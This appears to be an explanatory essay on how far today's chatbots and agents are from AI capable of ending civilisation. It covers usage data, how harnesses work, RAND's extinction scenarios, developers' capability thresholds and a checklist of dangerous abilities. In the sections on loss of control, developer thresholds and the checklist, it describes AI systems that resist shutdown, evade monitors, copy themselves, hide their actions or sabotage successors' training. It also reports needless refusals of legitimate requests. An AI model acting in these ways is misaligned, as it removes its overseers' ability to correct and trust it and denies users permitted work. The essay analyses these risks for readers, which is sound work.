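# From chatbots to civilisation-ending AI: how to judge the distance

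## What people use AI tools for, and what the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought. Most people now encounter it through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which reply in ordinary language to whatever someone types. They also encounter it in the summaries that search engines show above their results, and in programs that make pictures or video from a description. Many AI researchers, including some who build these products, think that later systems could end civilisation. Others find this far-fetched, or too remote to plan for. Much of the disagreement is about how far a tool that drafts emails is from a system that could do harm on that scale.

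The case for a very long distance starts from the limits of chatbots. A chatbot does nothing until somebody types, then returns some text and stops. It has no hands or money, it sometimes makes things up, and most of what it is good at, such as finding a fact, tidying a letter or drawing a picture, people could already do more slowly. Search engines have given anyone with a phone access to a large part of the world's published knowledge for two decades without ending civilisation. On this view, anyone who claims that AI could end it needs to explain how. Saying that AI will get better is not enough, because improving a search engine does not turn it into something else.

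### What people do with chatbots

The description of the tool in that argument is fair. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Their report, *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% ever use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and six in ten read the AI summaries in search results. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of all adults, or roughly six in seven chatbot users, use them to search for information. Smaller shares of adults use them for fun or entertainment (25%), making or editing images and videos (24%), medical advice (20%) and news (13%). Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it excludes people without jobs.

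Surveys depend on what people remember and admit to, but OpenAI has the messages themselves. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the plans that individuals hold (Free, Go, Plus and Pro). Each month OpenAI samples a million messages from adults, and a language model sorts them by topic so that no person reads them. The trade journalist Rijo (2026) examined the underlying files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* adds the figures for information seeking.

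| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, whatever the topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The categories come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard. It uses the Boston Marathon to illustrate the difference between seeking information and practical guidance. A runner who wants the qualifying times is seeking information, while one who wants a training plan suited to her own fitness is after practical guidance. The study describes information seeking as "a very close substitute for web search", which is what the doubter has noticed.

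OpenAI also sorts messages by what the sender wants. Asking means seeking information or clarification, doing means wanting an output or a finished task, and expressing means sharing a view or a feeling without requesting anything. Chatterji and colleagues put the split at 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. OpenAI's newer global statement, *From asking to doing* (August 2026), reports that people are more than twice as likely to be "doing" at work as outside it, and that asking is still the largest group outside work. This compares work with the rest of life, not one period with another as the title suggests. Work has been losing share on these plans, so the finding does not imply a general move from asking to doing, and OpenAI has some reason to like the headline because it sells the product. The Slovak blogger Mikolaj, in *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, calculated from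 the September 2026 data that Slovak messages were 42.7% asking, 28% doing and 29.4% expressing, which only hints that the 2025 split is out of date.

These percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. For June 2025, the OpenAI and Harvard study puts information seeking at 24% of messages, while the newer series puts it at 18.3%. Search Engine Journal found no explanation for the gap in OpenAI's documents. Changes within one series are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two. Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* reports a different ranking from outside OpenAI, based on 41,961 conversations that American volunteers shared between January and October 2026. Requests for images and design came first at 17.6%, followed by information and entertainment at 14.4% and writing at 12.7%. The panel consists mostly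 of phone users and the analysis counts whole conversations, so the results should not be expected to match OpenAI's. Neither source suggests that ordinary users spend their time on anything alarming.

### What the usage figures leave out

OpenAI's data exclude the two groups that matter most here, messages from business accounts and work done in Codex, its product for programmers, which writes and runs code. OpenAI acknowledges in its notes, as Rijo quotes them, that the data "likely understate business use". In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the company adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. So the fall in programming, maths and data requests from 13.5% to 4.6% is poor evidence that people have stopped using AI for such work. Some of them have presumably moved to a product outside the sample, though the published shares don't show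 how many.

The numbers also depend heavily on who uses the product. In 2025 Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. They compared this with an earlier study of Claude, a rival chatbot made by Anthropic, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. The first figure is a share of all messages and the second is a share of work-related conversations only, but the researchers attributed part of the gap to the different people each product attracts. A reader who had seen only the ChatGPT figure would have got quite a wrong idea of what people were using language models for.

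A use can also grow while its share shrinks. In the same study, work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of consumer ChatGPT use between June 2024 and June 2025, but their number rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. Programming's 4.2% share of the 2.6 billion messages people sent each day in June 2025 comes to about 110 million a day, which is too many to call a minor use.

Averages also hide the heavy users. In the American panel, the 131 heaviest users, about 1% of the members, sent 21% of all prompts, and the analysts removed them before computing the shares. Removing them makes sense for studying what a typical customer does, but it is nearly the opposite of what is needed to judge danger, because the harm a technology can do depends on its most capable use, and one can learn little about that from a typical message.

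### One model in three settings

The reason a chatbot can look like a search engine without being one lies in how it works. At its centre is a *model*: the trained network itself, apart from any product built on it. In a chatbot this is a large language model. Chatterji and colleagues describe it as a function that takes in a string of text and gives back a probability for every possible next token, a token being a chunk of text of roughly three-quarters of an English word:

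P(next token | all the text so far)

Billions of numbers, called weights, determine what the function does. Developers set them in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, they use example answers, grades from a second model, or checks against known solutions to adjust the weights again so that the model answers requests well.

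A bakery owner deciding whether to change her flour supplier could use the same trained model in three quite different ways.

In the simplest setting, the model answers using only the weights it learned in training and the text it is given. The software around it combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and her question into one text. It then runs the model, picks a likely next token, adds that token to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. She gets sensible general advice about comparing suppliers, but any prices in it are out of date or invented.

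When web search is on, the standing instructions also describe a search tool and a format for calling it. The model can then output a query in that format instead of an answer. The software detects the query, runs the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The weights don't change, but the added results let the model give the owner this week's prices with links. Most people's idea of AI as a better search engine comes from this setting.

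The model can also work as an *agent*, running in a loop where it uses tools to act, sees the result and acts again. The tools might open files, run programs, fill in web forms or send messages. For the bakery, the agent opens the accounts, adds up last year's flour, fetches three price lists, writes a short program to compare them, gets an error, corrects the program and drafts an order, which it places if the owner has given it permission. A run can last hundreds of steps with nobody typing. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a task is called the *harness*.

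The doubter is right that a language model only returns text, but that text can be a command, and if a harness executes it, something happens in the world. The doubter is also right that a person has to start the process, though one instruction may set off a long chain of actions.

Running a model in a loop does not make it competent, and it gives a weak model more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the job, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These numbers are not a forecast, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and errors do not arrive independently. But an improvement too small to notice in a chat window can decide whether an agent finishes a long job.

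Few people have this setting in mind. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what kind of AI they think of first, less than 0.5% named agents, while 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines.

Many image generators are diffusion models. Their developers add noise to millions of captioned pictures and train a network to remove it. The finished system starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's description. Other image generators produce an image as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces a sentence. Both kinds output a picture, which doesn't carry out any actions. A chatbot can offer both text and images because its developers have attached image generation to it, alongside search.

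In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between a product and the model it runs on. ChatGPT is a *consumer tool*, meaning a product for the general public built on a model. Its name has stayed the same, but by September 2025 it had run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, among others. "I tried ChatGPT and it couldn't do it" is therefore a report about one model, on one date, in one setting. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it.

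### The three inferences behind the doubt

The other end of the distance is *transformative capability*, which a system has if its abilities are enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for good or ill. A system can have this capability before anyone has used it that way. One able to double the pace of medical research for decades might qualify, and so would one able to bring down civilisation. Evidence that AI is nearing transformative capability is therefore not in itself evidence of catastrophe, which would depend on the particular abilities involved and on whether anything prevented it.

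With the terms in place, the doubt turns out to be an argument in several steps. It starts from something true, that people mostly use chatbots to look things up, write and make pictures. It ends at the claim that AI is nowhere near able to end civilisation. Three inferences carry it from one to the other:

- *From use to ability.* People use the tool for search and emails, so search and emails are about what its model can do.
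- *From the tool to the frontier.* The tool in front of me can do only so much, so the most capable models can do only a little more.
- *From today to tomorrow.* Today's frontier models could not end civilisation, so the models of the next several years could not either.

We already have some reason to doubt that how people use AI tools shows what the tools can do. The same weights can tidy a letter or run a hundred-step task, depending on the harness, so the popularity of tidying letters is little evidence of how well a model can handle the longer task. People are also slow to discover what a tool can do. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as in their first month. The count is cumulative, so it could only rise, but a doubling still means that users had tried only about half of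 these kinds of task in their first month.

How people use AI is still some evidence of what it can do. If a technology could do enormously valuable things, people with money at stake would probably find out and act on it, so a long failure to do so would count against the larger claims. The evidence to check is use by firms and programmers, most of which the consumer figures leave out.

Judging the most advanced AI from a chatbot depends on facts that no user can see in the chat window, such as which model produced the reply and what its developer has built but not released. A free plan may well give a different impression from a paid one. Predicting future AI from today's tools requires a measure of ability that stays consistent over several years and some reason to think that the trend will continue or stop.

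If any of the three inferences fails, so does the doubter's argument from everyday experience, although the distance might still be long for other reasons. People who are alarmed by AI can make the same mistakes in reverse, so their inferences need the same checking. One person reads a fluent essay and credits the model with general competence. Another sees a striking laboratory result and assumes that the system behind it is reliable and widely used, or assumes that two years of fast progress will continue until it leads to catastrophe.

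## Listing what a system would have to do to end civilisation

To judge how far a chatbot is from a system that could end civilisation, we need a description of that system. People who write about AI risk often skip this step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points to a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to a catastrophic threat. So it is fair for doubters to ask how a better search engine could end the world, and one way to answer them is to list what the system would have to do.

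### What counts as the end

Human extinction means that nobody is left. The collapse of civilisation means that people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but the arrangements that keep large societies alive, such as food supply, electricity and government, fail across the world for generations or permanently. A very large disaster, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, can kill millions, but most of those arrangements keep working or recover within years.

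A model can cross a danger threshold in an AI company's safety policy and still be far from able to end civilisation, because these policies also cover much smaller disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is aimed at existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, but one of its weapons thresholds starts at events comparable to COVID-19. A disaster that killed 8,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it would have to be about a million times larger to kill everyone.

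What an AI would have to do also depends on who supplies the harmful goal. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, treats malicious use by people as one of four classes of catastrophic AI risk. That class includes people who release an AI to pursue harmful goals by itself, so misuse and independent action can overlap. In simpler cases of misuse, someone who already wants to do harm asks a model for help. That person can do physical tasks and has money and a legal identity, so the model only has to supply the missing knowledge or skill. A system acting against everyone's wishes would have to find all of this for itself, or get it from people who didn't know what they were helping with. This kind of misuse therefore requires much less of the AI, although human plotters can lose their nerve, quarrel or attract police attention.

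Civilisation could also end gradually rather than in a single event. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes how researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken a society until a critical event triggers irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative kind is less likely, though she accepts that the hypothesis needs more support. If she is right, a list of one system's abilities will miss part of the danger, because many weaker systems could do the damage together.

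### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, asked in its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether an AI could kill every human. The report considered no lesser catastrophe and left aside whether an AI would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

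The RAND team began by supposing that an AI had gained the ability to launch all of the world's nuclear weapons, more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries. The explosions could not hit everyone directly. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team expected a cataclysm, but one that some people would survive, and they might rebuild. Other researchers at RAND have judged AI unlikely to directly trigger a major war, since leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, and deterrence, institutions and human oversight still restrain them.

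Engineered pathogens worried Vermeer's team more, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought near-total lethality was probably possible in principle, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

Their remaining case was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The AI would have to organise the production of a few hundred million tonnes without international monitors catching it.

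The team drew four requirements from these cases. The AI would need to have human extinction as an objective. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching weapons. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. And it would have to keep going without human support, because society would collapse well before the last survivors died. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

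This supports the doubter, since an AI doesn't gain control of a chemical plant by answering questions better. But most of the obstacles RAND found are to killing the last few survivors, and they shrink or disappear when the goal is collapse rather than extinction. An attacker with that goal can ignore the isolated villages and the refugees at the poles. A full nuclear exchange falls short of extinction in RAND's analysis but might still end civilisation. An AI that needs human support could do the damage before that support ran out, and a person could give it the objective. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is unlikely at present to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

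The cases also look too reassuring because they treat each threat separately, when a society already broken by one disaster would be less able to resist the next. But a scenario that physics permits may still be very unlikely, and Vermeer's team were sceptical of putting probabilities on such outcomes.

### Losing control without a villain

RAND's scenario assumes an AI that intends to kill everyone, which is a strong assumption. The scenario that researchers call loss of control doesn't require that intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) includes this scenario and is presented as a synthesis of the current scientific evidence. More than 100 experts helped to write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

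Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control. Regaining control may be difficult or even impossible, according to the summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The risk grows if the system is *misaligned*, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Such goals need not be hostile. A system meant to keep a service running might treat an attempt to switch it off as a fault to work around. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds a more ordinary concern from the same report, that agents act with greater autonomy and so give people less chance to step in before a failure does harm. The experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some find it implausible.

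This account removes extinction as an objective from RAND's list but keeps most of the other items, because escaping human control is not enough to end civilisation. A computer worm that spreads beyond its author's control has also escaped, and people clean it up. To threaten civilisation, an AI system would also have to resist removal and be able to do enormous damage.

Some developers think that giving an AI good goals would not guarantee human control over it. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, write that something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that those limits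 could move as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Their worry concerns systems that don't yet exist, and it's hard to test in advance.

### Where developers draw their lines

Companies have turned parts of this list into *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The table simplifies the main definitions from OpenAI and Anthropic.

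| Field | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole development of a biological threat without human intervention |
| | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential |
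| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful weaknesses |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
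| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| | Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

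The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers the same three fields. Its levels for weapons and cyberattacks apply to models that would give attackers enough extra help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. For AI research, it sets one level for models that have substantially sped up progress and another for models that could automate the work of any Google team working on improving AI. It also sets a level for harmful manipulation, which is close to RAND's requirement that an AI be able to persuade people.

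These definitions address part of the doubter's argument about search engines. OpenAI measures biological help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, which included search engines, so a model that only finds web pages faster should not qualify. The company also limits its main categories to harms that could not be caused with existing tools at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same people. The test is *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

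The table leaves out most of what RAND's AI would need. OpenAI puts three of an AI's possible abilities in a separate group of "research categories" because they don't yet meet its criteria for the main list: acting for long periods without direction, surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. Anthropic does have a threshold for misaligned systems. It applies to an AI that people rely on heavily and give wide access to sensitive assets, if that AI could plausibly commit sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. But developers have generally defined the help a model could give a person more precisely than the harm it could do alone.

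AI companies sometimes change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One revised the threshold for novel weapons, and another clarified what doubling the pace of AI progress meant (Anthropic, 2026). In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later it used the existing definition of Critical for its model Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names as the first to reach that level in cybersecurity. Anyone comparing two such announcements should check that the definition stayed the same.

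### The indirect route

People could build an AI that is very good at AI research, and that AI could help to produce the other abilities on these lists. So even if today's AI lacks most of what it would need, as the doubter might conclude, people would not have to build each missing ability separately.

If AI systems take over more of the work of designing and testing new models, progress could speed up. The next models would be better at many things, including AI research, which would speed up progress again. At some point, new models could have abilities that nobody set out to give them and that existing safeguards don't cover. One reason Anthropic gives for watching AI research in particular is that it could accelerate progress until all the other threats in its policy, and more, develop very quickly. OpenAI similarly worries that, at its Critical level, new risks could appear faster than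 its oversight could identify and deal with them.

To see what Anthropic's threshold would require, suppose that in a normal year developers train their models with three times as much computing power and find methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in "effective" scale. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of improvements (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. So if AI speeds up improvements in method but not the supply of chips, it has to triple the pace of those improvements to double the overall pace of progress.

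Sceptics of the indirect route point to bottlenecks of this sort. If AI makes a share *p* of the research work *s* times faster and leaves the rest as slow as before, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of the work goes ten times faster, the total speed-up is only about 1.8 times. If 90% of it does, the speed-up is about 5.3 times, close to the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical definition. This is a simple model in which the steps follow one another and the problems don't get harder. An AI that writes code very quickly may therefore change the overall pace very little while researchers wait for experiments to finish, and automating the last slow steps could matter a great deal. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that doubling what goes into research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

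A faster pace would supply some missing abilities sooner than others. Skill at hacking or persuasion depends mostly on software, so a better model could have it as soon as training ended. Running a world without people would require robots, power stations and factories, which take time to build. The indirect route therefore gives more reason to think that dangerous skills could arrive suddenly than that an AI could soon do without humans.

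An AI company may come to depend on a model for much of its research. If that model were misaligned, it could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems includes this possibility. A model could do such damage even if AI progress continued at its ordinary pace.

### Capability and power

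Even a system with every skill on the list would have to use those skills to affect the world. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes one camp that considers today's AI systems overrated and fundamentally limited, and expects them to stay that way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make an argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that doesn't depend on such limits. They accept that AI may keep improving and may transform the world, as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades and to leave people in charge.

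They separate capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change the world around it. A brilliant prisoner has capability and not much power. Several things stand between an AI's capability and any power to do catastrophic harm:

- *Access.* A system needs permissions, accounts, money and machines. Organisations usually grant these a little at a time, after the system has proved reliable at less important work.
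- *Physical limits.* Experiments, factories and supply chains take time, however clever the planner. Factory owners took decades to reorganise their work around electric motors.
- *Defences.* Attackers will not be the only people with AI. Defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses, and many protections don't depend on the model at all. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message no matter who or what wrote it.

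Good answers to written questions don't remove the practical barriers to producing a weapon. The International AI Safety Report gives this view some support. According to Inside Privacy, the report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI's abilities in biology and chemistry raise the real-world risk from weapons, because those barriers remain.

Critics reply that people may give a system access long before there is good reason to trust it. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that professionals such as doctors had taken up chatbots quickly, without the slow, careful process that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Competition also encourages companies to move quickly. OpenAI wrote in its November proposal that it had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its most capable models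 in September 2026 to work on safety. A company that expects to lose ground to competitors by being cautious has a reason to be less cautious, though OpenAI's pause shows that a company may accept that disadvantage.

A system might also take access that nobody gave it. Breaking into computers means getting past permissions, so the gap between capability and power is unusually small for this ability. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy could bypass the restrictions and monitoring that the company relies on to manage all its other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have the same tools and usually more resources. That may well be true for a large software company, but it's less convincing for a hospital that runs old machines and has nobody to update them.

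Defences are uneven in biology as well. Engineers can sometimes repair a software flaw within days, but OpenAI notes that society has few safeguards against a new pathogen of the most dangerous class. The indirect route gives another reason to doubt the argument, since defences that keep up with today's pace might fall behind at five times that pace.

I think *AI as Normal Technology* most weakens the idea that a lone system could wipe out humanity soon after becoming clever, because the system would need a great deal of physical power in a short time. It is a weaker argument against the idea that misuse could lead to a very large disaster, because a person would supply much of the access. The two sides would mainly have to settle how much power a system can get without permission or slow physical work.

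### A checklist

The list below combines RAND's requirements with the developers' thresholds. It leaves out the intent to do harm, since a person can supply that and a misaligned system might do harm without it. No outcome requires every item. Someone misusing AI to cause a very large disaster might need only help with weapons or cyberattacks, whereas a system acting alone to cause extinction would need nearly all seven. The evidence for each item has to come from a system doing the task or something close to it, because a model can describe a task fluently without being able to do it.

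| Capability | Evidence that would show it | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carrying out long projects without direction | Repeated success at unfamiliar projects lasting weeks or months, including recovery from setbacks, with outside checks | Any system acting alone |
| 2. Breaking into well-protected computer systems | Success against realistic, up-to-date systems with active defenders, from a general goal and without human help | Misuse, and gaining access that nobody granted |
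| 3. Removing the need for scarce expertise in weapons of mass harm | Controlled comparisons in which people using AI do much better than others at safe stand-ins for the hard practical steps | Misuse leading to a very large disaster or worse |
| 4. Persuading people and avoiding detection | Experiments in which people act at real cost to themselves, and tests in which a system evades monitors that are looking for it | Loss of control, and any plan that needs unwitting helpers |
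| 5. Gaining control of money, equipment and physical systems | A system obtaining and running such resources without its owner's authorisation, and keeping them when people object | Collapse or extinction caused by a system acting alone |
| 6. Surviving without human support | For loss of control, copies that keep running despite determined efforts to remove them. For extinction, machines that maintain their own power, hardware and supplies | Lasting loss of control, and extinction above all |
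| 7. Speeding up AI research | AI progress at twice its earlier pace or more, for reasons that researchers can trace to automation rather than extra staff or chips | The indirect route to the other six |

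## Finding out which system an impression comes from

Most people's evidence about AI is their own experience or a clip a friend sent. We need to know which system was involved before that evidence can count for or against anything on the checklist.

### Seven questions to ask of an anecdote

- *Which model was it?* The name on the screen may not settle this. In OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced a version of that model tuned for everyday chat. A different version with the same name went on running in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer office tasks. Some products also switch models during a job. When OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, it left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).
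- *What was the date?* Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher from OpenAI's founding team, said in October 2025 that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" on a project of his. In February 2026 he wrote that they basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. Willison (2026), a software developer, collects both remarks on his weblog. OpenAI now generally retires models two generations back, as TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* reports, so the model behind last year's complaint has probably gone.
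- *Free or paid?* OpenAI's paid model beat its free one by about a dozen points in each generation on the company's internal test of web search, according to Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous*. Moving from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 added only 1.5 to 2.4 points. On that test, the choice of plan mattered at least five times as much as the generation.
- *How much reasoning time did it have?* A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so it can put little work into a short, immediate answer. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, which gives it room to try several approaches and catch its own mistakes. Paying ChatGPT users set the amount with a slider.
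- *Which tools did it have?* As with the bakery owner's flour prices, a model without web search may give old or invented facts. The harness also affects how well a model scores in tests.
- *What safeguards were on?* A refusal shows what the developer allows, and the model may be well able to do the task. OpenAI rates the chat version of GPT-6.2 as Critical in cybersecurity, and its tests found slightly more needless refusals of legitimate requests, as Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports. One user told OpenAI that GPT-5.6 was the only model usable for cybersecurity research. The newer models may be worse at that work or may refuse more of it, and the complaint doesn't reveal which.
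- *How hard was the task?* Weak models also succeed at easy tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2* advised readers who only ask questions, write emails or make images that they would probably notice no difference.

### What free users get

The answers to these questions differ a lot between free and paying users. By late November 2026, people on ChatGPT's Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, were using GPT-6 Luna, the lightest model in its family. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускає GPT-6.2* reports that the more expensive plans began to receive GPT-6.2 in ordinary chat on 23 November, and that OpenAI had not said when the others would follow. OpenAI charges developers 10 cents for every million tokens Luna reads and $2 for every million GPT-6 Sol reads.

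Paying users don't all get the same model either. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its general index, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57, each at its highest reasoning setting. Mynavi News reports that Astra cost $4.00 per task and Sol $1.01. Even a subscriber's impression of ChatGPT may therefore come from a model somewhat weaker than the best.

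The free model may still be good. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described free users as restricted to the weakest model, and OpenAI objected that the model was better than the one it replaced. The Decoder accepted this but still said that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning. The Think button on free accounts gives Luna more time and doesn't switch to a stronger model. The plan may hardly matter in some subjects. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI improves health responses for free ChatGPT users*, reported OpenAI's claim that its free default of June 2026 performed comparably to frontier models on the company's own health tests.

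Free accounts also include more than chat. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) lists web search, data analysis and limited use of Codex and Work, so a free user can try an agent. The guide, dated 13 August, names GPT-5.5 Instant as the free model, while the August version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* names GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI had started the change only a week before the guide's date. If a journalist writing about the free plan can miss the change, most users will too.

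Which Gemini model a person used can depend on the date as well as on whether they paid. IBTimes Australia's *Google Will Restrict Free Gemini Users to Flash Lite on Oct. 9* reports that free users of the Gemini app could choose Flash-Lite, Flash or Pro until 9 October 2026. The table in Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* lists only Flash-Lite for accounts without a plan. If one person "tried free Gemini" in September and another in November, they may have used models of very different strength.

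Few users had much experience of reasoning models when OpenAI last gave a clear count. In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, Sam Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%.

In July 2026 Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* put ChatGPT's paying subscribers at more than 50 million among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. By October the weekly total had passed 1.2 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. The paying share is only a rough guide to who sees the best results, since free users can press Think and a subscriber may not touch the slider. According to The Decoder, people largely ignored the menu for choosing a model when they had one.

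### Karpathy's explanation of the disagreement

In April 2026 Karpathy argued in a post on X that people disagree so sharply about AI partly because they use different systems. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* summarises his account. One group tried free ChatGPT or its voice mode at some point and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. Another group pays for the latest models, runs them in harnesses such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and uses them professionally for programming, maths or research. Karpathy thinks both groups accurately describe what they saw but talk past each other.

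According to Karpathy, paying for a subscription closes only part of this gap, because the largest gains have been in technical work. Someone who pays for the best model and asks it for recipes will see much less improvement than a programmer will.

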